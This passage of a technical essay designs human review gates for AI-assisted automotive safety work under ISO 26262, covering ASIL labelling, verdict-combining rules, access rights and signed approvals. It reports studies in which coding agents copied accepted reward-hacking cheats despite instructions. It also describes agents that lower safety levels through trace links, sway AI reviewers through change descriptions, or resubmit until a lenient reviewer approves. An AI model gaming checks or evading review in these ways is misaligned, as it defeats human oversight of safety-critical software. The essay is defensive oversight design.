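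Human ratings vary as well. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (2017), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues asked twelve practitioners in three groups to rate two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The groups discussed the hazards in each round, and some members changed groups between rounds. For a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, the groups chose ASIL A, B and C in the first round. In the second, two groups chose C and the third chose QM, so a gate with a threshold of C would have required a signature under two groups' ratings but not under the third's.

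The researchers then supplied rules for rating severity and controllability, such as speed thresholds. In the next round the groups gave three different levels for each hazard. In the last round they all agreed on ASIL A for unintended braking but still disagreed about the collision. The study is small, and controllability is especially hard to judge for a pod with no driver, steering wheel or pedals. Even so, it suggests that a second person's confirmation adds little unless it comes with a recorded reason that others can challenge.

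### Rules that protect the label

An AI tool can still propose ratings, as long as a person confirms severity, exposure and controllability for every hazard, including those rated QM, before the gate uses the result. If a hazard is wrongly rated QM, everything derived from it skips review. This check adds little work because the standard already requires an independent review of the whole HARA at every level, and a project has far fewer hazards than code changes.

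The reviewer also has to check the situations behind the ratings, because a team can lower an ASIL by describing situations too narrowly. Situations in each exposure class from E1 to E4 are about ten times as common as those in the class below. If a tool splits "driving among pedestrians" by weather, light and road surface into ten equally common versions, each may fall from E4 to E3, which lowers the torque hazard from ASIL D to ASIL C in all of them. A hundred versions could lower it to E2 and ASIL B. Taking the highest ASIL among the versions does not correct this, because they all have the lower rating. ISO prohibits inappropriately lowering an ASIL in this way and suggests combining similar situations. A language model can produce a hundred situations in a minute, so this problem deserves more attention than it did when engineers wrote the list by hand.

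Exposure can also be misunderstood. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that it can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of operating time it takes up. Reversing out of a parking space happens on almost every drive, which suggests E4, but it takes a few seconds, far less than the tenth of operating time that E4 requires. The record should state which measure the team used and why it suits the hazard.

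ISO rules out two other arguments that a model might produce. The team cannot lower a rating on the grounds that the planned torque monitor would catch the fault, because the HARA has to consider the system without its own safety mechanisms. It also cannot lower exposure just because only some cars have the motor. If the team has reasonable doubt about any rating, it has to choose the higher class.

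Once people have confirmed the ratings, ordinary software should compute the ASIL. The calculation is a table lookup, so a language model can only add errors. People make mistakes here too, as the wrong ASIL D in the Sphinx-Needs demonstration shows. The one exception in the table is the combination of S3, E1 and C3, which gives ASIL A, but ISO lets a team argue for QM if several unlikely situations have to coincide. The software should return ASIL A and leave that argument to a person.

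The gate should treat an item as ASIL D if it has no usable label, whether because its tag is missing, its trace link is broken or nobody has rated its hazard yet. This is called failing closed, which means blocking an item whenever information is missing. The gate sends the item to a person, who can repair the link so that the item takes its proper level. The rule does not require anyone to develop an unlabeled item, such as a seat heater, to ASIL D.

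For everything else, the software follows all the trace links up to the safety goals that the item serves and takes the highest level those goals had before decomposition. The following cases show the results for the motor controller.

| Item | Its own label | What the trace links show | Level at the gate | Signature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque monitor | B(D) | Half of a split ASIL D requirement | D | Yes |
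| Pedal-reading function | A | Serves one ASIL A goal and one ASIL D goal | D | Yes |
| Logging routine on the monitor's processor | QM | No argument for freedom from interference | D | Yes |
| New file written by a coding agent | None | No link to a requirement | D | Yes |
| Charging-status display | QM | Only hazards that people have confirmed as QM | QM | No |

Any change that lowers an item's level needs its own signature. The software can detect such a change by computing the level before and after it, which is more reliable than watching the label field. Access rights can prevent an AI tool from editing that field, but a tool that can edit trace links can lower the level without editing the field. If a coding agent deletes the link from the torque monitor to its requirement, the monitor still counts as ASIL D. If the agent points the link at an ASIL A requirement instead, the computed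 level falls to A, and a person must sign the change before it can proceed.

Who should sign depends on why the ASIL fell. A new controllability rating should go back to the independent reviewer of the HARA. A claim of freedom from interference needs a signer who understands how the programs share memory and processor time. The level before the change should determine how independent the signer must be, because otherwise a drop from D to A would also relax the check on that drop. Raising the level doesn't require this extra signature, although it may require more development work.

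### The cost of reviewing too much

These rules will send some items to review unnecessarily. A missing label usually adds one short check. But a team that imports thousands of old files without trace links could overwhelm its reviewers in the first week, so it should repair the links before turning on the gate.

A label that is too high costs much more if it stays in place, because the ASIL also determines how the team develops and tests the item. At ASIL C and D, for example, the standard highly recommends tests that compare a design model with the finished code. Khastgir and colleagues note that these tests add considerable cost, and describe a constant pull towards lower levels in the industry as a result. Engineers should therefore be able to get a signature for lowering a label quickly when the case is good. If it takes months to correct a level that is too high, they will be tempted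 to start with one that is too low.

Some companies may prefer to lower the gate's threshold to ASIL B, so that a C item labelled one level too low still gets reviewed. Six of the 36 combinations of ratings give ASIL B, compared with four for C and D together, so the number of reviews could rise sharply. The lower threshold would still miss the 22 or 78 items in the example above, since all of them were labelled QM. Checking the ratings in the HARA takes less work and catches both kinds of error.

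The bracket rule is the hardest to justify in terms of reviewer time. If the team chose QM(D) for the torque calculation and D(D) for the monitor, the calculation probably has more code and changes more often. Suppose engineers change it 1,000 times a year and each review takes fifteen minutes. Reviewers would then spend 250 hours a year, more than six working weeks, on code that the standard lets the team develop under ordinary quality management. Spending that much time on harmless changes may also make them read the important ones less carefully.

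A company could reasonably require signatures on QM(D) code only for changes that might affect the monitor's independence, such as a new shared sensor, memory area or library. If an AI tool identifies those changes, the gate again depends on a label that no person has checked. A fixed list of files and interfaces, which people approve and the tool cannot edit, is safer, even though the gate will sometimes stop harmless changes.

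## How human and automated verdicts are combined

Once the gate has an item's ASIL, it needs a rule for combining automated and human verdicts. Automated checks usually return a pass or a fail within minutes or hours. A person may approve, reject, or not answer for a week. Six states and a short decision function are enough to cover these cases.

### The states and the rule

| State | Event | Next state |
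|---|---|---|
| Draft | The author, a person or an AI tool, submits a fixed version | Automated checks |
| Automated checks | All checks pass, ASIL C or D | Awaiting human review |
| Automated checks | All checks pass, QM to ASIL B | Approved |
| Automated checks | A check fails or cannot run | Rejected |
| Awaiting human review | Every required reviewer approves | Approved |
| Awaiting human review | Any reviewer rejects | Rejected |
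| Approved | The final recheck succeeds | Released |
| Approved | The final recheck fails | Rejected |
| Approved or released | Someone edits the item | Draft, as a new version |
| Rejected | The author revises the item | Draft, as a new version |

"Released" here means added to the shared code or the approved set of documents, usually long before the car goes on sale. When someone edits a released item, the old version stays in use until the new one passes the gate.

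The workflow software runs the following function whenever a check finishes or a reviewer answers, and again just before release.

```
decide(version):
    level = highest ASIL the item serves, before decomposition
            (if unknown, use D)

    if any authorised reviewer rejected this version: return REJECTED
    if any required check failed or could not run:    return REJECTED
    if any required check is still running:           return AUTOMATED_CHECKS
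    if level is QM, A or B:                           return APPROVED
    if every required reviewer approved this version: return APPROVED
    return AWAITING_HUMAN_REVIEW
```

The software applies the lines in order, checking for reasons to block an item before checking for approvals. A high-ASIL item that is not blocked but lacks a complete set of approvals reaches the last line and waits. The table gives the result for every combination of verdicts.

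| Automated checks | Human verdict | ASIL C or D | QM, ASIL A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Approve | Approved | Approved |
| Pass | Reject | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pass | No answer | Waits | Approved |
| Fail | Approve | Rejected | Rejected |
| Fail | Reject | Rejected | Rejected |
| Fail | No answer | Rejected | Rejected |

For ASIL C and D, an automated pass is necessary but not sufficient. All three rows with an automated fail end in rejection, and an automated pass without a human answer leaves the item waiting. The row with a pass and no human answer is the only one in which the ASIL changes the result.

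Reviewers rarely see a failed item because the software sends it back first. When an item has both a fail and an approval, it is usually because the final recheck found a new problem after the reviewer signed. For items below ASIL C, "approved" means only that this gate needs no signature, and the reviews that ISO 26262 requires still apply.

### Silence and disagreement

An item waits until a reviewer responds, however long that takes. A timer can change who receives the request, but it must not change the verdict. For example, the software might ask a deputy after two working days and alert the safety manager after five. The deputy needs the same competence and independence as the original reviewer, so the company has to appoint deputies before reviewers go on holiday. If requests often reach the safety manager, the company probably has too few reviewers. Automatic approval after a deadline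 would hide that shortage and let through the most items when reviewers were busiest.

When two reviewers disagree, the rejection should stand. Suppose each would catch 60% of serious errors, independently of the other. If either could block an item, they would stop 84% of those errors (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If one approval were enough to pass it, they would stop only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, which narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it.

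A reviewer can also be wrong to reject an item. The author can then ask the reviewer to withdraw the rejection, or take the dispute to a person named in the safety plan who is at least as independent as the reviewer. If that person overturns the rejection, the original objection and the reasons for overturning the rejection both stay in the record. A revised version should go back to the reviewer who rejected the previous one. Otherwise an author, or a coding agent that can resubmit indefinitely, can make trivial edits until the item reaches a more lenient reviewer.

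### Changes after approval and mixed changes

An approval covers one exact version, so any edit sends the item back to draft. Reviewing every edit is safer than exempting cosmetic ones, as engineers will ask. Most such exemptions would be harmless, but in code like AUMOVIO's, the comments contain the requirement numbers and the ASIL tag, so an edit to a comment can cut the link between the torque monitor and its safety goal. Showing the reviewer only what has changed since the last approval saves time.

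An approved item can also become unsafe without being edited. Suppose one engineer changes the units of the pedal signal while another changes the monitor that reads it. Both changes pass their checks separately, but together they make the monitor compare a percentage with a voltage. The recheck before release therefore has to run on the combined code. The reviewer also has to review the item again if its parent requirement or ASIL has changed since the approval.

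When one change touches items with different ASILs, the whole change takes the highest level and needs all the reviewers its parts require. Suppose a coding agent tidies 40 files, three of which belong to the torque monitor. The author should split this into a three-file change at ASIL D and a 37-file change at QM, if each works without the other. Renaming a signal is harder to split because the program will not compile with only some of the files updated. In that case, all 40 files wait for the ASIL D reviewer, who can concentrate on the three monitor files and anything else that affects them.

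### Accepting an item that failed a check

Sometimes a reviewer is right and the check is wrong, as when the pattern checks penalised AUMOVIO's engineers for leaving out unnecessary pointer tests. A gate that doesn't allow false alarms to be overridden would push engineers to add useless code or switch the check off for everyone.

The MISRA coding rules have a formal process for deviations, and the compliance guide from MISRA (2020) covers the records, permits and justification involved. In the forum thread *How to handle Guidelines that are mentioned as 'Required' in 2012* (2022), MISRA replies that a project may deviate from a "required" guideline with suitable justification and approval, but may not violate a "mandatory" one.

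A review gate can use the same distinction for all its checks. The periods below are reasonable starting points, and each company has to set its own.

| Why the check failed | Is an exception possible? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Yes | Until the code, the check or the assumption behind the exception changes |
| Real violation of a rule that allows deviations | Yes, if the design makes it safe | Until a fixed date, no later than the next software release |
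| The check could not run | Only if an engineer has done an equivalent check another way | Five working days |
| Violation of a mandatory rule or a safety requirement | No | Not applicable |

The safety plan should name the people who can grant an exception, and they should not include the author or the reviewer. For an ASIL D item, it makes sense to choose someone outside the author's department, as for an I3 review. The engineer who maintains the check should confirm the technical explanation. An AI tool may draft the request, but a person has to grant it.

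The exception record identifies the exact version, its ASIL, the check and what it found. It also gives the reason for the exception, the supporting evidence, any added protection, the end date, and who requested and granted it. The software then reruns the check with the exception on file and reports "pass with exception". The verdict table still applies, because the item still needs a pass and a signature, and the reviewer sees the exception before signing. After the end date, the software blocks any further release that depends on the exception.

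If the failed check has exposed a real safety fault, the fault should be managed under the clause on safety anomalies in Part 2 of the standard rather than through an exception.

### Why a second AI cannot supply the approval

A company short of reviewers may want a second AI model to approve what the first one wrote. Apart from the standard's wording, a practical objection is that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched one third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so buying the checker from another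 vendor helps less than one might expect.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a stronger effect among AI judges. They compared language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges scored chatbot replies, essays and similar material against fixed criteria, and the researchers compared the scores with human ones. On one decision model's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The study did not cover engineering work, and some of the human scores may be wrong, but the results give little support for treating a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

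Zinovyeva and colleagues warn of the same problem in automotive code, which they call "correlated blind spots". They also cite security research by Dimitris Mitropoulos and colleagues in which the description of a code change swayed automated reviewers. An attacker who could practice against a copy of the review system got past it in every case tested. A coding agent that can resubmit its work and rewrite the description has a similar advantage, even without any intent to deceive.

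An AI reviewer can still be one of the automated checks. It can stop an item or leave comments for the human reviewer, but its approval counts only as an automated pass.

### How well models review safety documents

The most detailed recent test on requirements is *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026). Three people, two of them with decades of experience, agreed on the faults in 13 requirements for a small robot on the International Space Station. Ten models then looked for the same faults, each in 100 separate runs. In the median run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the faults and wrongly flagged 11% of the points that had none, while GPT-5 found 47% and wrongly flagged 24%. Results also varied between runs of the same model, with Opus 4.7 finding from 13% to 50% of the faults.

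Opus 4.7's detection rate depended heavily on the kind of fault. It found about half of the ambiguous requirements but missed around nine in ten of the incorrect ones. It missed every unnecessary requirement in all 100 runs, so pooling the results of more runs would not have helped. For the torque monitor, such a model might flag "switch off quickly" as vague, but it would be much less likely to flag a precise limit of 500 milliseconds as too long to protect a pedestrian a few metres ahead.

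These results probably understate what a well-designed tool could do, because Shefa and colleagues gave the models no worked examples or special training. Newer models may also do better, although in this study GPT-5.5 found only 30% of the faults, fewer than GPT-5. Models also do better on some other requirements work. Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026, *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*) tested models on five tasks, including finding trace links in an industrial project, and report moderate to high results, depending on the task.

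The evidence on assurance cases, the wider family of documents that includes safety cases, is weaker. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models produce 960 reviews of four cases, two of them automotive. In one success, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that a drug pump's safety case gave no evidence for its claim to have dealt with overdoses. But Gemini 2.0 Flash reported missing evidence for a claim in the same document that had it, apparently because two claims shared a label. All four models sometimes invented details or overlooked unfinished parts of an argument.

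Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of faults, so they could not measure what share the models found. They did measure agreement between the models' scores using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, and got values from −0.16 to 0.15. These low values are consistent with the finding that models share errors, because two models can give a safety case different scores and both overlook the same missing test. All four models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones could be considerably better. Until someone tests current models against known faults, a company has little basis for letting a model's review of a safety case replace a person's.

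### What other agents learn from a verdict

A verdict can also influence agents that read it later. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code could not pass. The instructions told them not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code. The software labelled that code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

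Rejecting cheats did not stop all the agents that later saw them from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, almost always labelled "rejected", went on to cheat. When an added line stated that an audit had reversed an acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Models differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A company could run a similar test on its own agents before giving them access to a shared project history.

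The wording of the gate's states matters more because agents read them as well as people. An item that has passed its automated checks should appear to agents as "awaiting human review", never as "accepted". Vaid recommends granting the accepted label only after code has passed tests hidden from the agents. It also seems sensible to keep rejected versions and exception records where people can read them but coding agents do not load them as examples. This is a precaution without direct evidence, since Vaid leaves open whether hiding rejected cheats stops agents from copying them.

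### Routing by ASIL or by confidence

The gate described so far sends items to people according to their ASIL. The main alternative is to let an AI checker clear items when its confidence is high and send the rest to people. This is attractive because an ASIL measures how much harm a failure could do, not how likely a particular change is to be wrong. ASIL routing requires a signature for a corrected spelling mistake in the torque monitor but not for a difficult change to a QM function.

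Research in other fields shows that confidence routing can greatly reduce human review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) simulated physicians checking how an AI model had classified patients' treatment histories. The method estimated confidence from physicians' earlier decisions on similar cases. To reduce the remaining errors to 5%, it needed 46% less human review than random selection and 28% less than selection by the model's self-reported confidence. More data for setting the threshold also helps. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a test of one of these decision models, the median share of cases escalated fell from 32% to 13% as calibration examples increased from 96 to 384, and the measured risk also fell.

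A model's own statement of confidence is a much worse guide. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), ChatGPT gave a wrong answer while rating its confidence at 9 or more out of 10 on 6.7% of all the legal cases tested, Perplexity AI on 15.0% and Meta AI on 31.7%. In *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers of scientific papers, every combination of model and prompt stated higher average confidence than human reviewers did. If stated confidence decides which cases people review, nobody sees the confident errors. Passing the uncertain cases to another model also helps little. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

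The strongest reason to keep ASIL routing for dangerous items is the size of the possible loss. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a study of legal decisions, compares the cost of a wrong automatic decision with the cost of a human review. In its simplest form, this comparison favours skipping the review only when the probability of an error times its cost is less than the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs €100, an undetected error in the torque monitor costs €10 million on average, and the reviewer would catch it. Skipping the review then makes sense only if the probability of an error is below 1 in 100,000. To show that with 95% confidence, a company would need about 300,000 comparable items that the AI had cleared without error. Few carmakers will have that record for one kind of item, and a new version of the model could make it out of date. Reviewers also miss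 errors, but even if they caught only half, the break-even probability would rise only to 1 in 50,000.

ASIL routing is also easier to audit, because people set the level before the AI tool starts work and the tool's stated confidence cannot change it. However, routing depends on the level being correct, and Wu and colleagues found that models often get it wrong.

Confidence is still useful as long as it is used only to add human attention. Above the threshold, it can help reviewers decide where to look first. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of 3,408 conference papers into ten aspects, such as originality and the quality of the evidence. Human judgements on three aspects, combined with AI assessments of all ten, predicted the papers' scores almost as well as human judgements on all ten. The best three aspects for humans to judge were those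 that mattered to the final score and on which the AI's ratings did not track the human ones. A language model inferred the human judgements from old reviews, so this is only indirect evidence about how reviewers would work in practice. For the torque monitor, a company could likewise put timing limits at the top of the reviewer's checklist and naming conventions at the bottom, without dropping either.

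An item labeled below the ASIL threshold needs no human signature by default, but it can be sent to a person if the model's confidence is low. This could catch some high-ASIL items that were labeled too low, but only when the model is not confident. A person should also review a small random sample of the items the model passes with high confidence, because otherwise the company can't learn how often those passes are wrong.

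## Enforcing the rule with access rights, identities and signatures

The decision rule protects the motor controller only if every change to a high-ASIL item has to pass through it. The gate must also verify that each approval came from the person named in the record and applies to the version about to enter the shared code. Meeting these requirements takes access rights, identity checks and signatures, all on servers that the AI tool cannot change.

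### Why a prompt is not enforcement

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the AI tool's instructions, such as "never approve an ASIL D item". A language model usually follows such an instruction, but the instruction only influences its output. In O'Reilly's *My AI kept pushing me to ship so I asked it why* (2026), a developer describes telling a model that every open task belonged in the current release. The model labelled some tasks as acceptable to postpone, even though it quoted the instruction correctly in the same message. This is one anecdote, and the model only made a suggestion. Vaid's experiments provide stronger evidence: nearly all the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to break an explicit instruction.

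A script on the developer's computer is only slightly better. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a check that anyone could install with one documented line. The agents that needed it most were the least likely to install it, because the step had nothing to do with their task. Later repairs kept introducing new gaps. Local checks are still useful for quick feedback, but the gate has to repeat them on a server.

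The server also needs its own trusted copy of each check. If a check is defined in the same repository as the code, the server should test each change against the definition people have already approved, and any edit to that definition should need separate approval.

### Three conditions for the mechanism

The usual conditions for such a mechanism date from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The hard case was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program. A coding agent also has a legitimate account and can run programs, and it can do damage without malice.

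Anderson's answer was a "reference monitor", which compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what that user may do. The part of the system that does the checking must meet three conditions:

- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

For a review gate, "always" covers every route into the shared code, the approved requirements and the safety case, including bulk imports, urgent fixes and changes by administrators. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same conditions. If an import program can write directly to the requirements database, the company has to protect and test that program as carefully as the gate.

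To resist tampering, the gate's code, settings and records must be out of reach of every account that an AI tool uses. The size condition is a good reason to keep language models out of the decision. The decision function has about ten lines, and engineers can test it with every combination of verdicts, which they cannot do with a model.

A commercial code host, the service that stores a company's code and manages changes to it, does not meet the size condition. Anderson criticised an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions as too large to verify, and a modern code host is surely larger. A company can reduce its dependence on the host by writing a small separate program that rechecks the signed approvals before each release.

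Anderson shows permissions as a matrix, with users and programs in the rows and the things they can access in the columns. A matrix for the motor controller might look like this:

| Account | Working copy | Shared code and approved documents | Approvals | Gate settings and list of signers | Approval log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Read and write | Read | None | None | None |
| Author | Read and write | Read | None for own work | Read | Read |
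| Reviewer | Read | Read | Sign, within recorded authority | Read | Read |
| Gate service | Read | Add approved versions | Verify | Read | Add records |
| Gate administrator | None | Read | None | Change, with a second person's consent | Read |

The AI tool can still draft anything, including a new trace link or a lower ASIL, but only in the working copy. It has no access to the log because agents may copy rejected work they find there.

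### A separate account for the AI tool

The matrix is useless unless the system has identified every user, as Anderson's concept presupposes. Each AI tool therefore needs its own account. An agent that works under an engineer's login has the engineer's right to approve, and the log cannot show which of them acted. An agent on an engineer's computer should run in an isolated environment, without access to the engineer's browser sessions, passwords or signing keys.

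S-CORE hosts its code on GitHub. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), the platform treats its own coding agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor to an open-source project. When Copilot proposes a change, the automated workflows that build and test the code wait until a person starts them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators can now skip this step to get test results sooner. In a high-ASIL project, skipping it is reasonable only if the workflows hold no credentials that can approve a change, merge it or alter the gate.

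GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot's approval of a pull request, a proposal to merge a change, can count towards the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default. Administrators can control it for the whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. A company with high-ASIL code should keep it off at the enterprise or organisation level, so that one project's administrator cannot enable it. Otherwise, one person and one model might satisfy a rule that requires two approvals.

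Some companies want AI approvals. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests*, Bates of the messaging company Customer.io reports 500 AI-approved pull requests without a production incident, while the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. That is attractive for ordinary web software. However, zero incidents in 500 changes is compatible with an incident rate of up to about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, at 95% confidence), and the earlier torque monitor example called for an error rate below 1 in 100,000. A fault in the monitor might also stay hidden until a rare driving situation exposed it.

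### The authority register

The company needs a register of who may sign which work product, and up to which ASIL. The gate checks this register every time someone approves an item. The names in the following extract are invented.

| Person | May sign | Highest ASIL | Department | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer | Motor control code | D | Motor control | March 2027 |
| Okafor | Motor control code | B | Brake software | March 2027 |
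| Rossi | Motor control code, test reports | D | Brake software | January 2027 |
| Lind | HARA, safety concepts | D | Corporate safety | June 2027 |

Suppose Meyer asks an AI agent to change the torque monitor, an ASIL D item. Meyer cannot approve the change because it counts as Meyer's own work. Okafor can approve changes only up to ASIL B, and Lind may not sign code, so only Rossi can approve it. The register also shows a staffing problem, since nobody can release Meyer's work on the monitor while Rossi is away.

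Each entry in the register of authorized reviewers should be based on evidence of competence and expire unless a manager renews it. The register should also list each reviewer's department and direct superior, because the independence levels depend on them. The gate must keep old versions of the register so that an auditor can check whether a reviewer had authority on the day of signing. When a reviewer leaves the company, the right to sign ends at once, but earlier approvals remain valid.

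Most code hosts have a simple form of this register. GitHub's *About code owners* describes a text file that lists file-name patterns and the people or teams responsible for each. When someone proposes a change, GitHub requests a review from the owners of the affected files, and administrators can make that review compulsory. GitHub reads the list from the branch that will receive the change, so editing the list in a proposed change does not affect who is asked to review it.

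The code-owner file was not designed as a safety register, and its rules put several conditions on the gate:

- The file needs an owner itself, ideally the people who administer the gate.
- An approval from any one listed owner is enough, so a second mandatory signature needs a separate rule.
- When several patterns match a file, the last one applies, so the order of the lines matters.
- GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named person lacks write access. A server-side check should reject any version of the list with such an error, or with a high-ASIL file that has no owner.

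GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) announced a rule that can require a set number of approvals from a named team for particular files or folders. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. A carmaker could use the same rule to require one approval from the motor control experts and another from the safety department.

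Both features match files by name and do not take ASILs into account. A new trace link can make a file part of an ASIL D function without the file moving to another folder. The gate service therefore has to determine the ASIL and the required signers itself. The file rules serve as a second layer of control for folders known to hold high-ASIL code.

### Nobody approves their own work

Code hosts can stop authors from approving their own changes, and GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes this as the default. Another setting, listed in GitLab's API, controls whether people who added commits (saved changes) to a merge request may approve it. High-ASIL projects should forbid this too, because a reviewer who corrects one line becomes a co-author, and somebody else should check that line.

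AI tools make it harder to identify the author of a change. If an engineer pastes a model's code into a file and submits it, the host correctly records the engineer as the author. But if the engineer asks an agent to make the change, the agent's account submits it and the engineer looks like an independent reviewer. The engineer chose the task, wrote the instructions and probably expects a certain solution, so their approval adds little independence.

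GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that when an engineer asks Copilot for a pull request, that engineer's approval does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer has to approve it. For other agents, the company has to build an equivalent check. The gate should record who started each agent session and treat that person as an author. If a timer or another agent started the session, the gate should record the person responsible for that automation, and block the item if nobody is named.

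This rule may be hard for a small team to follow. When most engineers use agents, nearly every change needs a second qualified person, even if the engineer who instructed the agent has already read the change closely. The extra work is justified for ASIL C and D, because someone who already has a solution in mind is less likely to notice that the instruction itself was wrong.

### Fresh authentication and a signature on one version

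An approval should also show that the reviewer was present. In the GitLab feature request *Require password authentication for merge request approval*, a user from a regulated field explained that without a password check, somebody could claim that another person had approved the change on a computer that was already logged in. GitLab now lets administrators require a password or a company login at the moment of approval.

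Proof that the engineer is present at signing becomes more important when AI agents can operate a computer. The proof must be something that software on the engineer's machine cannot supply alone, such as a touch on a physical security key. If the company uses single sign-on, the login service must require the engineer to authenticate again at each signing instead of reusing an earlier session.

The reviewer then signs a cryptographic hash of the item. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. The same file always gives the same value, but changing the torque monitor's limit from 50 to 500 milliseconds would give a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the signature applies to one exact version of the item.

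Because a changed requirement also calls for a new review, the signature has to cover more than the item's text. The signed approval record for the torque monitor might contain:

```
item:               torque monitor
content hash:       SHA-256 of the files under review
requirement hash:   SHA-256 of the parent requirements
ASIL at the gate:   D
automated checks:   pass, with the hash of the report
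exceptions:         none
authors:            coding agent 7, instructed by Meyer
verdict:            approve
signer and role:    Rossi, ASIL D code reviewer
time:               from the gate server's clock
```

Rossi's private key signs the whole record, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The private key should stay inside a smart card or security key. Before a software release, the small verification program can then do the following for each high-ASIL item:

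1. Compute the hashes of the item and its parent requirements.
2. Find the required approval records with those hashes and verify their signatures.
3. Look up each signer's authority and independence on the date of signing.
4. Confirm that no signer is among the authors and that no rejection of this version stands.

If any step fails or a record is missing, the program blocks the release.

A signed commit identifies the account that made a change, but the author's signature is not evidence that another person reviewed it. Signed commits are still useful because they make the list of authors more reliable.

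*How we independently verify and sign every Arkis release* describes a working example from blockchain finance. An auditor at the security company Cantina signs the exact compiled program that its client Arkis will publish. The signature belongs to the individual auditor, who is "willing to be named as the reason it shipped". The companies use Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools. One tool confirms who the auditor is and puts that identity into a certificate that soon expires, which removes the need to protect a permanent signing key. Another records the signature in a public log, where lenders and partners can check it.

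A carmaker could copy most of this design but would probably keep the log private, because its reviewers' names and the timing of its changes are confidential. A personal signature may also make reviewers more careful, but Cantina's account includes no measurements of this effect, and some engineers may instead become reluctant to sign.

### A log that nobody can rewrite

The approval log has to hold rejections, exceptions and changes to the register as well as approvals. The gate service may add records, and no account may edit or delete them. A common way to expose later changes is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

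hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(hash of entry *n* − 1, followed by record *n*)

Altering record 500 in a hash-chained log of 10,000 records would change its hash and the 9,500 hashes after it. A computer can recalculate them all in well under a second, so a chain that one administrator controls is weak evidence that the records are unaltered. The protection comes from having someone else hold a copy of the latest hash. If the gate sends that hash to the independent assessor every evening, the assessor can detect any later change to the entries it covers. New entries stay unprotected until the next copy is sent.

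Two individual proposals from 2026 would standardise parts of such records. *rer-artifact* (Cardillo, 2026) describes a sealed record of what an AI agent did, whose integrity "does not depend on trust in the operator" after sealing. *EP Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) defines a signed human authorisation for one exact action and requires an online store that marks each authorisation as used to prevent reuse. Both are internet drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after about six months, so a company should borrow the ideas without depending on the formats.

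### Settings in a code host

On GitHub, most of the enforcement comes from protected branches. A branch is a line of development, and the shared code normally sits on the main one. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists rules that administrators can apply to a branch, and the following matter most for a review gate.

| Condition for the gate | GitHub setting | Before an administrator acts |
|---|---|---|
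| Every change needs a review | Require approved pull requests | Not required |
| An edit cancels earlier approvals | Dismiss outdated approvals | Off |
| The last person to edit cannot be the only approver | Require someone else to approve the latest change | Off |
| Only the gate service can report the gate's verdict | Name the expected source of a required check | Any source with write access |
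| Checks run on the combined code | Require branches to be up to date | On once the administrator requires checks |
| The rules bind administrators | Do not allow bypassing | Administrators are exempt |
| Nobody rewrites the history | Block forced changes and deletion | On once the branch is protected |

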